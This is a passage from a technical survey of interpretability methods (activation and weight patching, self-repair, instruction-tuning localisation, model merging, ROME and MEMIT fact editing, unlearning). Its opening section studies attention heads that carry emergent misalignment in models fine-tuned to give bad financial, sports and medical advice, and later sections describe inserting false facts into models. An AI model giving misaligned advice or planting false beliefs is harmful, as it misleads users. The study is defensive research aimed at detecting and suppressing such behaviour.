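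The random heads came from the same layers, and the answers remained coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the differences are large for the financial and sports models, so the top five heads are necessary for much of the misalignment in those two models. The evidence that they are sufficient is weaker. Copying all five into the base model produced about half of the shift towards the misaligned direction in the financial and sports models and about a fifth in the medical one. This measures a shift in activations, not whether the base model starts giving bad advice.

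The three common heads could still do different things in each fine-tuned model, so the study also swapped their outputs between the models. On average, the swapped outputs had 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on how strongly a model preferred misaligned answers. This suggests that the heads do something similar in each model. But the medical model had written all the test answers, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

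The results are much weaker evidence of what training changed. The LoRA updates covered both the attention and MLP layers, and Haseeb and Tahir note that a head's output includes the effects of everything upstream. The effects of three quite different updates in earlier layers could therefore all pass through the same heads. The models also shared a starting point and random seed. If these heads already strongly influenced the kind of advice the base model gives, they might rank highly after any training that changed its advice. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model in the same way would be a useful control. Haseeb and Tahir did train a model on good medical advice, but used it only to check that replacing the medical model's top five heads made little difference there.

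Shared heads could still be useful for detecting or suppressing misalignment, no matter which parameters training changed. But removing the heads' contribution wouldn't undo those changes, and other components might still produce the behaviour.

### When later layers compensate

Replacing an activation also changes what later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect compensation for many individual attention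 heads.

This makes it hard to judge importance by removal. Suppose an early component adds 10 to the answer's score and a later one always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the early one added. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction of 7, so the score falls by only 3. The score would also fall by 3 if the later component were a true backup, which adds nothing until the early component is removed and then adds 7.

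One can distinguish these cases by weakening the early component gradually. A backup that switches on would do nothing until some threshold, while a component that always subtracts would change in proportion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal and measured the contribution of later components, which roughly followed a straight line:

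contribution = own part + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal: 1 in the normal model, 0 when the experimenter removes the signal and −1 when the experimenter reverses it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Those 52 components oppose the signal even in the undamaged model, so most of the apparent repair is opposition that weakens along with the signal. The study covers only one task and only components selected for their link to words about truth and falsity, so such opposition may be less common elsewhere.

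The same problem can distort patches between models. When an experimenter copies an activation that is stronger in the fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model's later layers may cancel part of it. Fine-tuning might have weakened this cancellation, so a small effect in the base model would be poor evidence that the activation is unimportant in the fine-tuned model.

True backups may exist as well, and a search of the undamaged model can miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how to find them by first removing the main circuit and then looking for components that have become important. In the misaligned Qwen models, this method could show which components produce the bad answers that remain after replacing the top five heads.

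## Replacing weights and replacing activations in the same models

Copying a head's weights instead of its output helps show whether fine-tuning changed the head itself, because the base model then supplies the head's input. Sun and colleagues ran both experiments on the same models and scored them the same way, and they found different components with each method.

### A common measure

The study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. It used six kinds of instruction from IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The six kinds included writing only in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title.

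One next word can't show whether a whole answer follows an instruction, so Sun and colleagues, like Haseeb and Tahir, measured the model's internal state. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen token position:

v = average of (stream with instruction − stream without instruction)

They computed this direction at every layer, added it to the base model's residual stream, and kept the layer where adding it best restored instruction-following. In the 3B model, this was layer 17 of 28. With the direction added, the base models followed the six kinds of instruction about as well as the tuned models did.

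To score a component, they put its tuned version into the base model and measured how much closer the stream at that layer came to v:

restoration score = [similarity(base with component replaced) − similarity(base)] / [similarity(tuned) − similarity(base)]

Like the fractional effect in causal tracing, the score is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it closes the whole gap. They averaged the score over many prompts. In weight patching, they replaced the component's weights and let the base model run normally. In activation patching, they copied the component's output from the tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues had done.

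Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights and one set of output weights, and the researchers copied all three. For each attention head, they copied only the query and output matrices. In the two newer models, several heads share the same key and value matrices, so copying those for one head would have changed the others too.

### A shortcut for screening neurons

The 3B model has 672 heads and 229,376 neurons. Testing every head took about six minutes, but testing every neuron took 25 hours, and in the 13B model it took 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore also used an approximation based on gradients:

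change in similarity ≈ Σ (tuned value − base value) × slope of the similarity with respect to that parameter

The sum is over the component's parameters. The slopes come from the base model and can be computed for all components at once, without a separate experiment for each. Dividing by the gap between the tuned and base models, as before, gives an approximate restoration score. This approximation reduced the time needed to score neurons to 6 seconds in the 3B model and 28 seconds in the 13B model.

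| Share of the exact method's top components that the shortcut also found | 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 heads | 66% | 68% | 66% |
| Top 1,000 neurons | 80% | 53% | 49% |

The shortcut is useful for screening, because random choices would have found less than 1% of the top neurons, but it missed about half of them in the larger models. Sun and colleagues ran the exact neuron test in only a few cases, so most of their neuron rankings depend on the shortcut. Their tests of whole groups of neurons are more direct, because Sun and colleagues copied the chosen weights and checked the model's answers.

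### Source, routing and execution

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. The two sets of components had little overlap in any of the three Llama models.

Sun and colleagues then tested the selected components in groups. Disabling a few of the heads chosen by activation patching sharply reduced the tuned model's accuracy, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons chosen by weight patching reduced accuracy even more, and copying their weights restored much more of it. The pattern was similar on the title task in all three model sizes.

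They describe three roles that would explain these results. Source components have fine-tuned weights that help create the internal state for following the instruction. Routing components collect that state and pass it on. Execution components come after the layer where v was measured and turn the state into words. The early neurons seem to be sources and the middle heads to do the routing, while later neurons do most of the execution. Restoring the later neurons also recovered much of the behaviour, but restoring the later heads recovered little.

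Two further findings fit this account. The important heads attended much more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model. Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons using only one set of weights at a time. Either set of input weights reproduced much of the full ranking, while the output weights reproduced it much less well. This suggests that tuning mainly changed when the neurons respond and had less effect on what they add to the residual stream.

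The contrast between heads and neurons is probably somewhat exaggerated. Restoring a head meant copying its weights, which favours components chosen by weight patching. It also left out the head's keys and values, where some of the relevant changes may be. The comparison across all six tasks used equal percentages of heads and neurons, but in the 3B model, restoring 5% of the heads means copying about 26 million parameters, while restoring 5% of the neurons means copying about 106 million. A fairer comparison would copy the same number of parameters and include whole groups of heads with their shared keys and values.

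### Tracing back from the heads

If the early neurons provide input to the middle heads, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to those neurons. For each of the top 20 heads from activation patching, Sun and colleagues computed which change in the head's input would most increase the similarity to v. They ranked earlier neurons by how much their weight changes pushed the input in that direction, and compared the top 200 with the neurons that weight patching had found directly.

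The average overlap was 0.35 in the 3B model, 0.34 in the 8B model and 0.37 in the 13B model. The overlap for the best-matching head averaged 0.54 to 0.57 across tasks. Two random sets of 200 neurons would have almost no overlap, so this is some evidence that the neurons and heads belong to the same mechanism.

But both rankings multiply the same weight changes by slopes derived from the same similarity score. Neurons with a strong general effect on that score could appear in both lists even if the chosen heads had no special connection to them. Tracing back from random heads in the same layers would show how much of the overlap comes from this general effect.

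The neurons also differed between tasks. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task and tested all six tasks, the improvement was usually largest on the task they had used to choose the neurons, though other tasks also benefited somewhat. The division between heads and neurons was more consistent than the particular components involved, and it also appeared on the capital-letters task in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models.

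### Using the scores to merge models

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge three models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B: one for instructions, one for mathematics and one for programming. For each head and neuron, they set negative scores to zero and gave each model a share in proportion to its score:

share of model k = score of model k / sum of all the models' scores

If a neuron scores 0.3 in the instruction model and 0.1 in the mathematics model, the merged neuron gets 75% of the instruction model's change and 25% of the mathematics model's. If no model has a positive score for a neuron, each model contributes an equal share.

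The method had the best average in three of the four combinations they tried. Those averages include IFEval, the source of the instruction-following tasks, and leaving it out changes the result:

| Models merged | All six tests: score-based merge | All six tests: best other method | Without IFEval: score-based merge | Without IFEval: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instruction | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
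| Code + mathematics | 33.2 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instruction + mathematics | 37.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

The scores therefore helped preserve instruction-following, but there is little sign that they helped with the other skills. The merged code and instruction model scored 54.0 on IFEval, far above the instruction model's own 35.5, so the merge must have done more than preserve an existing skill. Shuffling the scores among components before merging would test whether the gain depends on identifying the right components.

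### Copying a head from later in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, compared copying weights with copying activations between earlier and later checkpoints of the same pre-training run. They studied Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used the same task that Zhang and Nanda had used in GPT-2 small, where a sentence names John twice and Mary once, and the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred "John" for a period. At its worst checkpoint, the 160M model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, but it later became almost always right.

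In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin found the attention head that contributed most to preferring the right name. This head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. At the worst checkpoint of the 160M model, the same head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training.

They then transferred this head to the early checkpoint in two ways. First, they inserted the output that the late head had computed on the same prompt. This tests whether the late output can help the early model, but that output also reflects what the rest of the late model had learned. Second, they copied the head's query, key, value and output weights, and the early model computed a new output from its own activations. This tests whether what the head itself learned is useful when it receives the early model's activations.

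The table shows how much each copy raised the score of the right name relative to the repeated one:

| Model | Late output copied | Late weights copied | Share of the early-to-late gap closed by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.58 | +1.60 | 35% |
| 410M | +0.75 | +2.58 | 68% |
| 1B | not reported | +1.53 | 41% |

With the copied weights, the models preferred the right name on 69%, 89% and 81% of prompts. The improvement depended on which head was copied. Copying the weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Copying the output of another head with a similarly large output had almost no effect in the 160M model and made the 410M model worse.

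Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy in the 160M model only from 32% to 36%, so training had evidently changed what the head computes, not just the size of its contribution.

This head therefore does more than relay information, unlike *d* in the toy model, whose weight had no effect when copied. Copying the head's weights helped more than inserting its output, perhaps because the copied head could adapt its output to the early model's activations, while the inserted output was fixed. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two copies as tests of different questions, so the difference in effect size is hard to interpret.

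The head still depends on other components. In the fully trained 160M model, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name reduced the head's attention to the second mention from 93% to 68%. In the early 410M model, also copying the weights of eight heads that promote the right name closed 88% of the gap, up from 68% without them.

These results also count against a general rule that neurons store skills while heads only route information. Dahiya and Blondin copied all four of the head's matrices, whereas Sun and colleagues copied two. The two studies also used very different models, tasks and kinds of training, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

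### Does restoring the state show where training wrote the skill?

Weight patching gives better evidence than activation patching about where training encoded a behaviour. If copying a neuron's weights from the tuned model restores part of that model's internal state, the changes to those weights can contribute to that state. But concluding that the skill is stored in that neuron requires several more assumptions.

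One assumption is that the internal state is a good stand-in for the skill. The direction v comes from the tuned model, so components score higher when they make the base model more like the tuned model. Adding v to the base model was enough to make it follow instructions such as writing in capitals, so the base model could already do much of what the instructions required once it was in the right state. The early neurons may contain the link from the instruction to that state rather than the ability to carry out the instruction.

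Sun and colleagues checked their locations in the 8B model with a second measure, scoring each component by how close the replacement brought the model's next-word probabilities to the tuned model's. They found nearly the same heads and neurons, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of v, although the second measure also uses the tuned model as its target.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Sun and colleagues kept only the six IFEval tasks for which they could extract a strong direction, and all six concern the form of an answer. Skills that don't depend on one clear internal direction may be organised differently.

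In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) provide some evidence of such a difference. They trained LoRA versions of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. They had each base model write answers using the keys and values that its fine-tuned version had computed for the prompt. Like dynamic weight grafting, this uses fine-tuned weights for some words and original weights for others.

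Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the base model, but extracting data in a fixed format and converting sentences into a formal structure did not. For these tasks, the model needed its fine-tuned weights while it was writing the answer. Results about instructions such as "write in capitals" may therefore be weak evidence about skills that require new processing at every word. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models relied less on the stored keys and values for their habits, so the difference between habits and these tasks was less clear.

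Patching one component at a time can also miss changes that only work together. Suppose the output is a × b, and training raises both a and b from 0 to 1. Copying both into the base model restores the full output of 1, but copying either one alone gives 1 × 0 = 0, so each gets a restoration score of zero even though both are necessary. The gradient shortcut also gives each a score of zero, because the slope with respect to one is the base model's value of the other, which is 0.

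Joint effects of this kind seem to be common in instruction tuning. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) took five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B, split each model at a late layer, and combined the earlier part of one version with the later part of the other. The study measured the difference between the scores of the tuned model's and the base model's preferred next words, at the first word where the two models disagreed. Replacing the base model's late layers with tuned ones raised this difference by 0.76 when the earlier layers came from the base model, but by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. Testing the late layers only in the base model would have missed about two thirds of their effect.

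Some fine-tuned models lack this dependence. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematics, the tuned late layers raised the score by 3.43 when placed after the base model's earlier layers and by 3.28 when placed after the tuned ones. In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained models to give the same answers but requested the format either in ordinary language or with an invented code. Learning the code made the late layers depend more on the tuned earlier layers, by 5.6 points in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. How a behaviour is divided between layers can therefore depend on how the model learned to recognise the request.

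Sun and colleagues partly address this problem by testing whole groups. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons together recovered much of the tuned models' instruction-following. They also found that disabling a small set of early neurons could cause a sudden collapse, even though no single neuron explained the behaviour. But they chose the groups using individual scores, so they could still have missed a neuron that only helps in combination.

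Mixed models can also behave in ways that neither original model does. In an experiment described in *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model moved the measured score to −0.48, far past the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. A large effect in a mixed model may therefore overstate what the inserted part does in the fine-tuned model. Zhou recommends measuring the effect of tuned late layers twice, once with the base model's earlier layers and once with the tuned model's. Doing the same for individual neurons would show which have an effect on their own and which depend on other changes.

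## Knowledge editing and whether causal tracing shows where to edit

Causal tracing suggested that the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL store facts about a subject. If that is right, rewriting the weights of one such layer should change a stored fact. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this, and it works well. But Hase and colleagues later found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work.

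### An MLP matrix as a store of keys and values

ROME treats W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a lookup table. The neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name are the key, k, and the layer's output is the value, Wk. These are different from the keys and values in attention. To make the model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location, ROME replaces W with a matrix that returns a new value for the Space Needle's key and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

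Meng and colleagues compute the key and the new value, v, before changing any weights. For the key, they run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations. For v, they use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output at the last subject token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

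The remaining step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already stores and the columns of V their values, and assume that W is already the best least-squares fit between them. The standard condition for such a fit is

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The new matrix should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must satisfy W(new) k = v exactly. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, changes the condition to

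W(new) K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Write C for K Kᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. This leaves (W(new) − W) C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

W(new) = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into W(new) k = v gives the missing vector:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA update with r = 1. C measures which neurons tend to be active together. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

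To check the formula on a two-by-two case, let W and C both be the identity matrix, the key k be (1, 0) and the new value be (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1).

The edit also changes the outputs for keys that partly resemble the edited one. The original matrix sent (0.6, 0.8) to itself, but the edited one sends it to (0, 1.4). An edit can therefore affect similar subjects. C limits how much the outputs for common keys change. If C had rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), meaning that the two neurons are often active together, the edit would change the output for (1, 1) by only half as much, but it would also change the output for (0, 1) somewhat.

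### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeated edits soon interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones instead of requiring an exact match for the new ones:

change in W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

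Here K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the differences between the desired and current values, and C₀ takes the place of C, scaled to set how heavily the old facts are weighted. In the two-by-two case with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

MEMIT also divides the work between layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range in which causal tracing had found that MLP layers matter most. For each fact, gradient descent first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at layer 8. The edits then close the gap between the current vector and this target, starting from the lowest layer:

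share for layer n = remaining gap / (8 − n + 1)

If the gap is 6, layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, or 1. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remaining 5, also 1, and so on. Each of the six layers therefore contributes about the same amount. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that an edit to one MLP layer changes the input to all the later ones, so one has to recompute the keys and the remaining gap after each layer.

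### Three tests of an edit

An edit can fail by not changing the answer, by changing it only for one exact wording, or by also changing answers about other subjects. Meng and colleagues made the CounterFact dataset to measure all three failures. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle, for which the original answer is correct and the model still gives it a higher probability than the false one.

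| | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning one layer on one fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After one ROME edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| After 10,000 ROME edits | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| After 10,000 MEMIT edits | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

For a single fact, ROME changes the answer about as reliably as fine-tuning and does far less damage to neighbouring facts. With 10,000 edits, ROME does no better than chance, while MEMIT still works. Neither method gives the model a full understanding of a new fact. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", the MEMIT paper, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits.

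These scores compare only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the new answer remains unlikely. Hase and colleagues instead measured how much of the possible increase in probability an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability after an edit, divided by the largest increase possible. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if the new answer's probability stays the same for similar subjects and 0 if it changes as much as it could.

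### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing had pointed to roughly the same place, so Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that these layers store facts.

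But two averages can match even when individual facts show no relationship. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and found that the layer with the strongest tracing effect varied widely. For many facts it was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there than a fact with a weak one.

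They edited each fact separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and compared the rewrite score with the fractional tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, so stronger tracing effects were associated with very slightly worse edits. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

They also tried to predict the rewrite score from the layer and the tracing effect. R² is the share of the variation in the rewrite score that the prediction accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

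| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Layer | 0.947 |
| Layer and tracing effect | 0.948 |

So once the edited layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost no information. But the 0.947 makes the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. An edit at the last layer changes the subject's vector after the final attention step, so it can't affect the next word. Most of the variation probably comes from the difference between that layer and the other eight, where nearly all edits succeeded and there was little variation left for tracing to predict.

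The paraphrase score is a better test because more of its variation came from factors other than the layer. R² was 0.279 with the layer alone and 0.303 with tracing added, so tracing still improved the prediction very little. The average of all three scores had a slightly negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

Many facts may be spread across so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding tracing effects to the regression raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929. They also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with different tracing windows, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

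### Five versions of the editing problem

Inserting a false fact differs from causal tracing, which restores a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, some closer to what tracing measures. The table uses their example prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain. Each pair of numbers gives R² for the layer alone, then for the layer and tracing together.

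| Version | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.947, 0.948 | 0.775, 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 0.294, 0.310 | 0.751, 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.857, 0.858 | 0.698, 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.880, 0.880 | 0.424, 0.436 |
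| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 0.422, 0.425 | 0.634, 0.666 |

They also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning of a single layer. Across all 20 combinations of method and problem, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation. The erasure results are especially surprising, since one might expect that deleting a fact, unlike adding one, requires editing the place where it is stored.

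The largest gains, about 3 points, were for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. This exception is small but statistically reliable. Fact Forcing is the only version that adds noise to the subject, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise explains the link. That makes sense, because tracing measures which activations can repair a noised run, and Fact Forcing trains the weights to repair the same kind of run. The link may therefore reflect how the model recovers from noise more than where it stores the fact.

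### Why edits work in so many places

These results led Hase and colleagues to hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to store it. An edit at one layer may override what five or ten others have added to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) adds a possible mechanism by showing that a rank-one edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

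Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with showing the importance of MLP outputs at the last subject token, which is also the best token for ROME to target. They regard it as a reasonable way to find where a model carries information during a run, but they object to using it to choose which layer to edit. They also warn against treating a successful edit as evidence of where a behaviour is located. Many researchers check a claim about location by editing the component and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere.

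The tracing peak for a single fact may also be too unstable to guide an edit. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower with the answer "Paris" had peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20, and two prompts about the Space Needle had peaks at layers 18 and 14. If the peak depends this much on wording, measurement noise could partly explain the missing correlation, and a more reliable measure of location might guide edits better.

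### One good layer for most facts

Later work supports the idea that the layer matters more than the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using an improved version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. On most datasets, the single layer changed the answer successfully more than 95% of the time and was nearly as good as choosing a layer for each fact. The exceptions were two models on WikiBio, a dataset with longer texts:

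| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

The first row overstates what is achievable in practice, because it uses the best of dozens of layers, chosen after the results were known. The second row also uses the test results, but a layer chosen on a separate tenth of the data usually did about as well. The best layers were similar across datasets but differed between models, so they seem to depend on the model.

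To avoid trying every layer, Datta and colleagues propose a score based on gradients:

layer score = Σ (gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new answer)

The sum is over a sample of facts, and each gradient covers only that layer's parameters. The score is high when the weights that affect the old answer also affect the new one. On WikiBio, editing the highest-scoring layer of GPT-2 XL gave a rewrite accuracy of 74.8%, better than editing the layer chosen by tracing but well below the best single layer. Across four datasets and three editing methods, the average gain over tracing in an overall editing score was only about 2%. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random, so it gives some useful information about layers in general.

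This is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found, since tracing can help choose a layer for a model without helping choose one for a particular fact. It may also explain why some later studies report that tracing works. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech, edits worked better at layers and words with higher average tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with editing success in two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. How well the two matched depended on the model. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked in many layers with weak tracing effects.

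Some evidence suggests that choosing layers separately for each input can help, but the benefit is unclear. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a version of Gemma 3 that handles images. The fine-grained generalisation score was 76.3 with layers chosen for each input, 75.0 with layers chosen by tracing and 70.9 with the last three layers. But the ordinary generalisation score was lower with layers chosen for each input (91.1) than with tracing (93.3).

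Researchers still differ in whether they use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a block of six layers for each model, while *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME at a default layer without tracing.

### Can a better method of localisation help?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), a direct reply to Hase and colleagues, provides the best evidence that locating facts can help with editing them. Guo, Syed and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that other ways of locating facts help. They distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later turn it into an answer. Because causal tracing measures effects on the output, they expected it to favour the components that produce the answer. Editing those could block one way of expressing a fact while leaving the model able to express it in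 other ways.

They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays and facts from the CounterFact dataset. To find the lookup layers for the sports facts, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they used path patching to find MLP layers that affect the answer through the components that extract it.

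They then fine-tuned only the chosen lookup components to give a new answer, with penalties for damaging other facts or general language ability. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, random components, all the MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters.

In tests that changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, the lookup edits gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions more often than edits to the other selections, by more than 40%. The training had used only sentence completion, so the edits had carried over to a new format. The lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about facts from CounterFact.

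They also tested whether the old facts were gone by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes and then asking about the other half. Models edited in the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup components. A model can't learn one athlete's sport from another's when the edited athletes play different sports, so the recovered facts were probably still in the weights.

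This is good evidence that location can matter, although most selections did about equally well when the task was to change the answer for every athlete in one sport. The relearning test was informative only for the individual athletes, because relearning was too easy in the whole-sport task and too hard in the CounterFact tasks. For those athletes, the researchers chose layers for the whole group of facts, so the results don't show that finding each fact separately would help.

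The two studies also measured success differently. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether an edited model gave the new answer to the same question or a reworded one, which edits at many layers can achieve. Guo and colleagues tested whether the change survived a different question format or retraining. There may be fewer locations where an edit can remove the old fact than where it can change the answer.

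Results from other work on unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model, are mixed. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) report strong results from combining existing unlearning algorithms with a better way of choosing a small set of parameters. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use controlled experiments to question whether restricting updates to particular parameters makes unlearning work better. *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a test with known storage locations, summarises the earlier evidence as showing that success does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

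Finding where a fact is stored may also not be enough to edit it cleanly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. Models that represented different information more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. If two facts share the same weights, locating those weights won't make it possible to change one fact without affecting the other.

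### From pre-trained facts to fine-tuned skills

None of this directly shows where to edit a skill learned in fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues studied facts from pre-training, using short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They caution that other kinds of knowledge and larger models may behave differently. ROME also computes its key from the last token of a subject, and a skill such as judging film reviews has no such subject.

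Their experiments also didn't test which parameters training changed to store each fact, since they had no version of GPT-J from just before it learned that fact. A further question is whether the location of a parameter update would guide editing better than causal tracing does. This can be studied in fine-tuned models, because their pre-trained weights are available.

The type of edit would matter too. Resetting part of a model to its pre-trained values can remove a skill only if fine-tuning changed something in that part. Writing new values can override the skill even in a part that fine-tuning left unchanged, as with parameter c in the toy model. The location of a skill could therefore show where to reset parameters without reliably showing where to write new values.

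Fine-tuning can also move the tracing peak. In *Moir*, the peak for factual recall in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. This doesn't show that the best layer to edit also moved. Chen and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were better at predicting which components would matter after further training, but they didn't test this with ROME.

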